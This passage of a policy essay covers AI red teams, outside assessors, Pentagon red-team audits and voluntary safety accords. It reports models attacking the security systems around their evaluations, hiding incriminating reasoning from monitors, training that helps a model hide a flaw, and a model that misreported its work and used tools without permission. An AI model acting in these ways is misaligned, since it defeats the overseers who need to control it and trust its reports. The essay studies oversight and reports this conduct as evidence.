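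One remedy would be to let a government body or another evaluator see the full evidence under the same duty of secrecy, and then state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Under Transluce's arrangement, the board committee receives the full report, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

### Critics of the two arrangements

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had only such authority as Anthropic could take back. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges replied that an accountant with such ties to a client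 would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR published an awkward notice about Anthropic's redactions, which is some evidence against the claim that it is too friendly. Social ties are also hard to avoid in a field where few people can judge this work and many of them know one another, but rules can reduce the influence of these ties. Charnock and colleagues point out that the United States bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work with a bank they examined, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

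The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. Removing METR would damage Anthropic's reputation, which probably protects METR while the public is paying attention. That protection is weak if public interest fades, or if METR's findings are about to embarrass the company more than removing METR would.

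Most critics of OpenAI complained that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

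OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

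The critics are right that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, and Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees. It states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz takes a fair view of the pilot. He welcomes the fact that OpenAI voluntarily admitted credible assessors, but maintains that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

The Slack complaint is more reasonable than it may seem, because an assessor who reads only the documents she asks for has to know what to ask for. On Slack, she could learn of a problem she had never considered from an engineer's casual message about a monitor that keeps failing. But Slack contains trade secrets and private conversations, so a company has good reason to refuse unlimited access. It could let assessors search the channels of the teams they are examining. Employees also need a way to approach an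 assessor without their managers knowing, because the people with the worst news are the least likely to ask for permission.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than OpenAI has offered. They want assessors to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and receive any information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other means fail. They also want the company to state publicly which recommendations it will adopt.

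They mention an option that would undo much of this, an exit clause that could let a company manage its legal and reputational risks by withdrawing before the findings are published. If companies used such clauses, the public would mostly see assessments that had gone well. An exit clause would be tolerable only if the assessor could announce that the company had used it.

They are more convincing about the weakness of voluntary schemes. A company that invites assessors in may have to give the assessors' records to a court or explain an embarrassing finding, while a competitor that refuses them avoids both, so the best-behaved companies take the largest risks. Banks covered by DORA don't face this problem among themselves, because a bank selected for testing cannot decline.

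### What the EU asks of AI companies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a step towards a common rule. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a company that signs must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its models, in addition to its own staff.

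The company does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the code, the company should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first case applies.

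The exception for companies that search for outside testers without success is understandable, because few organisations can do this work. The financial rules are stricter. A bank that cannot find testers with all the required experience may hire less qualified ones if it takes steps to reduce the added risk, but it must still run the test. An AI company that relied on the exception for every model would never face an outside test before release.

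The code also lets the company choose its evaluators and agree the work with them, whereas a bank needs a public authority to approve the scope and plan of its test. The requirement concerns tests of the model, so a company could satisfy it fully without any outsider examining the monitoring of its internal agents, where METR's employee found the misleading setting in three weeks.

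## From finding to repair

Attack teams rarely repair what they find, whether they work inside an organisation or outside it. They write a report, and someone else has to act on it. There are six stages between a successful attack and a safer system:

1. The team reports the weakness clearly enough for someone who was not there to understand it.
2. One person or office becomes its owner and takes responsibility for dealing with it.
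3. The owner decides how urgent it is compared with other work, and finds the money.
4. Engineers repair the weakness or make it harder to exploit.
5. Someone attacks the repaired system again.
6. A manager with the authority to do so accepts whatever risk remains, preferably in writing.

### The Pentagon's audits of 2012 and 2020

The Department of Defense's inspector general has twice checked what happened to military red teams' findings. *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) followed up on attacks by teams from the National Security Agency, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. The teams had obeyed their rules of engagement, but some had reported their findings badly.

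The Air Force team briefed the commander of Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico on 28 findings but put only 14 in its written report. The head of the team thought the others were not significant enough to include. One omitted finding was that someone had stored information from the military's secret network on its unclassified one. Leaving out even minor findings is risky, because an attacker can combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack.

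The Navy team gave two groups of warships recommendations that did not match its findings. The team's commander considered a standard list of recommendations more efficient because earlier tests had found similar problems. One of the team's reports to these groups contained recommendations but no findings specific to the aircraft carrier it covered, so the auditors had nothing to check.

At the Kansas National Guard's joint headquarters, the Air Force team wrote no report because it thought briefing the chief information officer was enough. The head of the communications branch therefore did not know that the team had found diagrams of the secret network in a shared folder on the unclassified one. The diagrams were still in the folder when the auditors visited.

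The organisations had corrected 44 of the 59 weaknesses that the auditors could check. They said the other 15 remained because staff assumed that a colleague had dealt with the problem, had never heard of it, had no money to fix it or could not think of a solution. Kirtland retrained its people to hide their badges when they left their buildings, but the training did not work. An Army information systems office had fixed one of three weaknesses, and the people who used to track them had left.

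Kansas had corrected five of its ten weaknesses and argued that two of the others were not its responsibility. It said that its public affairs staff monitored what appeared online about the Kansas National Guard, and that the National Guard Bureau controlled which websites people could visit. If Kansas was right, someone should have used the ten months since the test to settle who was responsible for these two findings.

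Federal rules already required each organisation to keep a "plan of action and milestones". For every weakness, the plan had to give the severity, the person responsible, the money needed, a completion date and progress so far. Three of the six organisations had no plan, and a fourth wrote one only after the auditors' visit, more than a year after the attack. None could show that it had reported its weaknesses to the required officials, and several had regarded the test as an internal matter.

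The red teams had encouraged this view. They normally worked at the request of the organisation they attacked, and the Army and Air Force teams had agreed not to share reports with the rest of the department, so that outsiders would not learn of the weaknesses. Such a promise probably makes it easier for a team to get invited, but it also means that staff at other bases with the same flaw don't learn about it, and that nobody at headquarters can see which flaws recur.

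Eight years later, DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) described much the same problems. Commands still did not consistently fix the weaknesses red teams found, or include the unfixed ones in their plans. They had not worked out how the weaknesses affected their missions, decided which fixes to pay for first, or passed the reports to the people who needed them. No organisation in the department was responsible for making them do these things.

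US Southern Command, which runs American military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, sent the auditors evidence of repair work on 19 of 41 weaknesses. The command may have fixed some of the other 22 without keeping records, but neither the auditors nor its own leaders could tell.

The inspector general made 14 recommendations, chiefly that the Secretary of Defense should put an organisation in charge of red-team findings. The organisation would look for weaknesses that recurred across reports, make commands rank and fund their repairs, and ensure that reports reached the right people. The Joint Staff, which supports the military's most senior officers, agreed to rewrite its instructions to require commands to report on their repairs, according to Defense One's *Stop Hiding Vulnerabilities Found By Red Teams, Joint Staff to Tell Military*.

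DoD OIG still lists four of these recommendations as open in a federal database. One is for Southern Command to rank its remaining weaknesses and repair the dangerous ones. The others concern the number of red teams, their training and their tools. The recommendation to put someone in charge of repairs is no longer on the list, which suggests that the auditors are satisfied with what the department did.

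That is encouraging, but it does not show that commands now repair more. The department had also agreed to everything in the 2012 audit. By August 2020, according to DoD OIG, it had closed 197 of 656 cybersecurity recommendations, and some of those still open dated back to 2011.

In the Navy's reply to the 2012 audit, the head of its cyber command reasonably objected that the red team's main job was to create realistic effects in exercises, and that it saw a network as an attacker would, without knowing everything its owner had to consider. A red team's suggested repairs may therefore be naive, but the team should still describe each weakness fully, because nobody else can do that for it.

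### Nineteen flaws left in a weapon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed cyber tests of new weapons in its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. One test team found that a weapon's developers had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier test, and it used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to put it in place. On another weapon, testers exploited ten weaknesses that earlier teams had reported.

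A manager who read only the paperwork for the first weapon might have seen 20 findings and an agreed solution. Only a second attack showed that 19 of the weaknesses were still there. This is a good argument for retesting, although one test is weak evidence about weapons in general.

Some officials questioned whether the findings mattered, complaining that the testers had received more information about the weapon than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that the extra information made up for the far greater time and money an enemy would have. The reply is convincing for a hostile state, which might spend years on one weapon, while in one case outside events left the testers only 41 hours.

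Repairs to weapons are also slow for good reasons. A faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Officials on one programme were supposed to install updates within 21 days, although fully testing one could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places. An owner waiting for a repair has to accept a known weakness for a while, and should record who accepted it and until when.

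### The engineers who built countermeasures

In the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, young engineers built missile countermeasures from commercial parts. The missile defence organisation set up the programme after a 1992 task force worried that simple countermeasures were getting too little attention. By 2003 the programme had completed more than a dozen projects, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the successful flight tests had changed much.

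If they changed little, it was probably because no designer had to respond. The agency did not automatically add a device built by engineers in Albuquerque to the threats it designed its defences against. The Board thought that Rumsfeld's 1998 commission, which built nothing, had perhaps affected the programme's management more than any other outside effort. Congress had created the commission by law, and the commission's report made the agency more willing to consider threats that intelligence had not yet observed.

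Another Air Force red team, which assessed new concepts and technology, counted itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. In one case, the Air Force limited initial production and later got a better product through an upgrade. Such changes are a more useful measure of a team's success than the number of weaknesses it demonstrates. But a team judged only by them might stop raising problems that managers are unlikely to fix.

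### Why a model weakness rarely has a clean patch

The numbers in a language model that produce one harmful reply also help to produce millions of harmless ones, so adjusting them to stop the harmful reply can change the harmless ones too. A programmer therefore cannot repair the model by changing faulty lines of code and leaving the rest alone.

Suppose a model refuses to write a fraudulent letter from a bank, but a tester finds that it will write one as part of a scene in a play. The developer can train the model on this example and many like it. Afterwards the model may refuse to help honest playwrights, or it may still write the letter in a poem.

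Developers combine several partial repairs. Retraining makes the model less willing to comply with harmful requests. Engineers can add a filter quickly because it blocks a kind of request or reply without changing the model, but it may also block harmless ones. Monitoring can connect suspicious requests across many conversations, but it may do so only after the harm has occurred. Developers can also restrict a dangerous ability to vetted customers.

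OpenAI used all four for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests, which try to get past safeguards, for forbidden help with hacking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. At Astra's rate, 85 of 1,000 such requests would get past the model's own training. If a filter caught 90% of those, a hypothetical figure, eight or nine would remain. This calculation assumes that the model and the filter make unrelated mistakes, but an attacker who disguises the subject of a request may fool both.

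OpenAI warned that these safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. By contrast, customers usually don't notice a good repair to ordinary software.

### Retesting with attacks the model has not seen

Before the release, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also tried new attacks. The old jailbreaks cannot show whether the model has learned to refuse a whole type of request or only the examples in its training. Hubinger and colleagues found that training a model on known attacks can even help it hide a flaw.

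A developer can get better evidence of whether a repair works by setting some attacks aside before retraining. If testers have found 20 types of attack, engineers could train the model on 15 while the testers withhold the other five. If those five succeed as often as before, the repair was too narrow. The testers need to withhold whole types, because a reworded version of an attack used in training is too easy a test.

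OpenAI also describes several rounds of attack and repair with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in prototype safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. For some tests, OpenAI switched off individual safeguards. Testers can then check each one separately, so that a strong filter does not hide a poorly trained model.

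The break-in at Hugging Face led to another retest. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation involved and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions. GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the break-in, unless the newer model had only become better at recognising the test.

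OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that the new model was less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. If the monitor relied partly on that reasoning, some of the drop may reflect less evidence in the reasoning rather than less misbehaviour. OpenAI noted that its evidence of models evading monitors came largely from tests in which it had told them to do so. That makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the reasoning would still be less useful to a monitor.

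### Findings and release dates

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for the o3 model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester who called the approach "reckless".

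The report relied on eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that the company had struck a good balance, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Automated attacks can do more in a week than people typing by hand could in 2023, but they do much less to shorten the later stages. If testers have five days and find something serious on the fourth, the developer has one day left to retrain the model and test it again, so it will be tempted to add a filter instead and hope that is enough.

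OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help, a level of danger the company calls Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing.

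OpenAI released the model even though it had become harder to monitor. The company published this finding, explained why it thought the risk acceptable and promised to keep investigating. The last of the six stages should work roughly this way, although outsiders had no say in what counted as acceptable.

Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

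News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release the model. Zeff reported that OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later models instead, which sounds more like a cancellation.

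This is the clearest case of a laboratory's own testers changing a release. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its instructions, which shows why old tests need to be repeated on new versions. The finding might have had less effect in ordinary circumstances. A launch would have been awkward because OpenAI had paused training the week before, after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

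### Advice, written answers and vetoes

A red team can have three kinds of power over a release:

| Power | What it means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | The team sends its findings to the people who decide | They can ignore a finding without giving a reason |
| To require a written answer | A named manager must state by a set date what will happen about each serious finding, and why | The manager may answer late or badly if nobody checks |
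| To block release | The launch waits until the team is satisfied | Managers gain a reason to limit what the team tests |

Microsoft's framework gives its red team an advisory role. For a high-risk model, executives receive a case for release that comes close to a written answer to the team's findings, but it addresses each danger as a whole and could omit a particular finding.

OpenAI's rules block a model based on its test results instead of giving a team the power to block it. In 2024, around the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised not to release a model above "medium" risk until safeguards had brought its score back down. In 2026 it released a Critical model after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It has also introduced an alignment test that can stop its own staff from using a new model. These rules make a careless launch harder, but OpenAI writes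 them and judges whether it has met them. Outside testers have less power. Their results inform OpenAI's review of a model, according to what appears to be the company's filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are voluntary too, so each company can lift any block in its own framework whenever it wants. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants these frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

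A red team should not be able to block a release over every finding, because every model has weaknesses and no model would then reach the public. A team with a veto would also share responsibility for each launch it allowed, and might start to defend its past decisions. A better rule would require a written answer to every serious finding, and block the release only if an answer is missing or a promised repair fails its retest. Managers could still accept a risk, but one of them would have to sign for it.

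The Pentagon had a rule much like this in 2012, and all six organisations broke it with little consequence. Closing an air base over a missing form would have been impractical. An AI laboratory can enforce the rule more easily by refusing to set a launch date until it has received the answers.

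## What makes an attack team last

Refusing to set a launch date works only while the company still has an attack team and must answer its findings. Many such teams close. The Air Force's 1976 stop order ended work on a more secure Multics, and the US government disbanded the aviation red team after the September 11 attacks.

To last, an attack team needs stable funding, so that one bad year or one angry manager cannot end its work. Its mandate has to outlive the person who set it up or protects it. It needs a supply of new staff, because good attackers can easily find other jobs. It also needs people who regularly use its results and would complain if the results stopped arriving. A team can keep its name after losing most of this, so its place on an organisation chart is weak evidence that it still does much.

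### The Navy's submarine programme

The US Navy's programme on the security of its ballistic missile submarines had been running for about thirty years when the Defense Science Board reviewed the Pentagon's red teams in 2003. The submarines carry nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden. An enemy who could track them might destroy them before they fired, so the Navy wanted to find any way to track them before the Soviet Union did.

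The Board credited the programme's long life largely to seven principles:

- a strong national purpose that people widely acknowledged
- stable and adequate funding
- highly competent people
- access to the details of the submarines
- independence to criticise
- direct accountability to a senior official outside the submarine programme's line of management, with the power to order corrections
- a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies, without being subordinate to them

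The reporting line dealt with a conflict of interest. A finding that an enemy could track the boats meant expense, delay and embarrassment for the managers who ran the submarine programme. An official outside the programme's management had less reason to play the finding down, and he could order corrections, so the response was not left to those managers.

The last principle mattered because the team used physics and engineering to work out what an enemy could do, while the intelligence agencies mostly knew what the Soviet Union was already doing. If the agencies had controlled the team, it might have ignored any threat they had not yet seen.

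The programme also changed what it studied. In the mid-1980s it turned to evaluating the intelligence agencies' findings, and later it took up terrorism and security in port. During the Cold War the Navy wanted the submarines to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear attack. Afterwards it wanted them to survive for days or months. A team that had studied only Soviet tracking would probably have been shut down soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

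The Navy's submarine hunters could use the findings too, since a method of finding American submarines might also find Soviet ones. So they became a second group that wanted the programme to continue.

One surviving programme cannot show which of the seven principles mattered most, and the Board did not compare it with programmes that had followed the same principles and closed anyway. Its national purpose probably did much to keep it going. It checked whether an enemy could find the country's nuclear missiles, and no admiral would want to justify ending that. Few attack teams have a purpose so hard to dispute.

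### The Pentagon's test office after May 2025

A team's mandate seems safest when it is set by law. Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by law in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The director's office, known as DOT&E, judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. It also pays for military red teams to attack networks during exercises, though most of its work is not red teaming.

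On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and argued that these slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* puts the contract staff at between 100 and 200.

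The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. It later regained some of them, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
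| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some of the programmes it no longer oversaw had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee even the remaining 173 programmes. Staff told the auditors that they were overseeing more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The staff had lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They thought weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops.

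Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says this was a warning about risk and that GAO had not confirmed a case. It adds that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons. Staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid legally required tests.

Hegseth's argument has some merit. People can also die because a weapon arrives late, and the armed services run their own tests, so some duplication is likely. But he offered little evidence for cuts this deep. Members of the congressional armed services committees complained that the department had still given no justification by May 2026, in a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August.

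The law did partly protect the office. The office had operated for 42 years before the cuts, longer than the submarine programme had when the Board praised it. Hegseth kept the office and aimed the cuts at functions the law did not require. The cyber assessment programme, which Congress had specifically directed in fiscal 2003, regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare regained one. Commanders also kept asking for cyber assessments, so demand may explain the recovery as well as the law does.

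The office kept reporting bad news, even under an acting director whom Hegseth had brought in from the Navy, one of the services it checks. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it found only 4 of the 11 systems it assessed that year operationally effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. But it assessed far fewer systems than in those nine years, when it averaged about 19 a year. The memorandum can explain only part of that decline in assessments, because it came eight months into the fiscal year.

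Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The lawmakers say the secretary has not complied. A minimum number of posts would have been easier to enforce, because "enough" is easy to dispute, although Congress would need to revise the number as the work changed. A right to publish is also less useful if the organisation being criticised controls the website. The lawmakers found that the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

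### Too few military red teams

Cyber red teams don't have enough people to keep up with demand. In its annual report, published in March 2026, the test office calls for more trained attackers to meet a growing need for realistic tests. It also calls for people who understand cloud computing, artificial intelligence and weapons that exchange data by radio.

The shortage dates back to at least early 2022, when a report from the office described the teams as "stretched thin", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s cybersecurity tests aren’t realistic, tough enough*. The teams often had too little time on a network and too few tools to imitate a sophisticated enemy. The office supported 45 assessments in fiscal 2021 and more than 70 in fiscal 2025, though the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of event.

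DOT&E also reports that red teams now find it harder to break into military networks and stay there. The defences have probably improved, but this means that each convincing attack takes more skill and time. If the Pentagon does not train more attackers, its teams could start failing because they run out of time, and commanders might mistake those failures for proof of security.

The office has tried to use its attackers more efficiently. In six campaigns during fiscal 2025, red teams kept their access to networks for long periods and used it in exercises for several commands, so they did not have to break in again each time. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep its access too. Better software would also help, but after more than four years of shortage, the Pentagon is unlikely to solve the problem without more people.

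### A standing team with changing members

A permanent team remembers which repairs failed last time and who promised them. It keeps its tools and practises using them, which probably helped Karger and Schell exploit a later Multics flaw quickly. Its work also becomes routine, so nobody has to argue for a test before every launch. The Defense Science Board recommended red teams partly to guard against inexperience, because senior Pentagon officials often stay in a job only briefly. A team that has been there longer than its managers can tell them if a predecessor has already tried their plan.

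Permanent teams also get stale. If the same five people attack every model, engineers learn their habits and train against their favourite tricks, so test results improve faster than the model does. The testers may also gradually adopt the engineers' view of what counts as serious. A permanent office can keep looking for work after its original question has been answered. For a crisis that threatens a whole organisation, the Board describes a red team whose final task is to disband.

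Most of these objections apply to permanent members, and an organisation can keep the office while changing its staff. The missile defence programme in Albuquerque did this by bringing in different young engineers for each project. They had fresh ideas, but they might have moved on by the time a designer considered a device they had built.

Staggered terms would preserve more of what the team has learned. Suppose a team of 12 replaces its four longest-serving members every year. Just after each change, four members are new, four have a year's experience and four have two. Nobody stays longer than three years, but at least eight people always know the systems. If the organisation instead replaced all 12 every third year, members would serve just as long, but each new group would have to learn the systems from scratch.

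Rotation works only if former members can find their next job without help from managers they have criticised. The Board found that people often considered red-team service the best training they had ever had, so recruiting may be easier than it sounds.

Outsiders can help estimate how much a standing team misses. Suppose the standing team lists 20 flaws in a product. Outsiders who have not seen that list find 15, including five that are on it. The standing team has found a third of the flaws the outsiders found. If it has also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 60, and the two teams together have found 30.

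Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams notice the same easy flaws, which is likely. The method also works better for separate software faults than for an AI model's weaknesses, which are hard to count. But a laboratory could repeat the exercise every year, and if the standing team's share keeps falling, the team probably needs new members or new methods.

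### Laboratory teams that closed

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

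In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that could match people at most work.

Neither was an attack team. Both teams closed and their mandates ended when their leaders left, though some of the people and research remained. OpenAI promised Superalignment a generous budget, set as an exact percentage, but nobody outside the company could make it keep that promise. The Pentagon's test office had nearly the opposite problem. The law gave it a duty that Congress could oversee, but did not set the number of staff.

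Later reorganisations, such as those of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's Preparedness team, are harder to judge, because the work may continue elsewhere in the company. An outsider can check whether the next model's system card includes the tests the old team ran, in similar detail. If they are missing, the company should explain why. Departures are a weaker sign, since people leave for many reasons, but a team that loses several experienced testers at once may lose most of its accumulated knowledge, even if the company keeps the team.

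### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, recount, President Trump published a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. The signatories were the companies behind most of America's leading AI models, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the administration in December:

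- **By 31 December 2026,** each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the break-ins of 2026. But a team that monitors models does not necessarily attack them, so a company could meet every deadline without a red team to check whether its controls work.

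The published deadlines don't cover the team's size, budget or lifespan. A company could give an existing group a new title in December and merge it into another department in March. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Voluntary commitments have advantages. The six companies agreed to have their teams in place about three months after signing, while a law could easily take years. They made the same promises together, so none has to fear being the only one paying for the work. Because the date is public, journalists and employees can ask whether the companies met it.

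Other arrangements secure different things:

| Arrangement | What it can secure | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A public promise, sometimes with a date | The company, at some cost to its reputation |
| Charter | The team's task, access and reporting line | Whoever issued it, preferably the board |
| Budget line | Money and posts for a fixed period | Whoever approves the next budget |
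| Law | A duty that someone outside the company can enforce | The legislature, or officials who fail to enforce it |

The first row can guarantee little, as an earlier set of pledges shows. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven companies made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 and that eight more followed in September. OpenAI was one of the first seven, but it still dissolved its Superalignment team ten months after making the pledge. President Biden's executive order on AI was more formal, but President Trump could revoke it by himself.

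Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. If it does, the experience of the Pentagon's test office suggests that the law should list the essential tasks, set a minimum budget and require the results to be published. A regulator would also need its own staff to check compliance, and a future administration could cut those staff too.

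Even without a law, a company's board could give its attack team a charter and funding for two years at a time, and require board approval before managers cut the budget or close the team. The company could also promise to announce any closure in advance and name who will take over each unresolved finding, so that managers could still reorganise the team but not quietly abandon its unfinished work.
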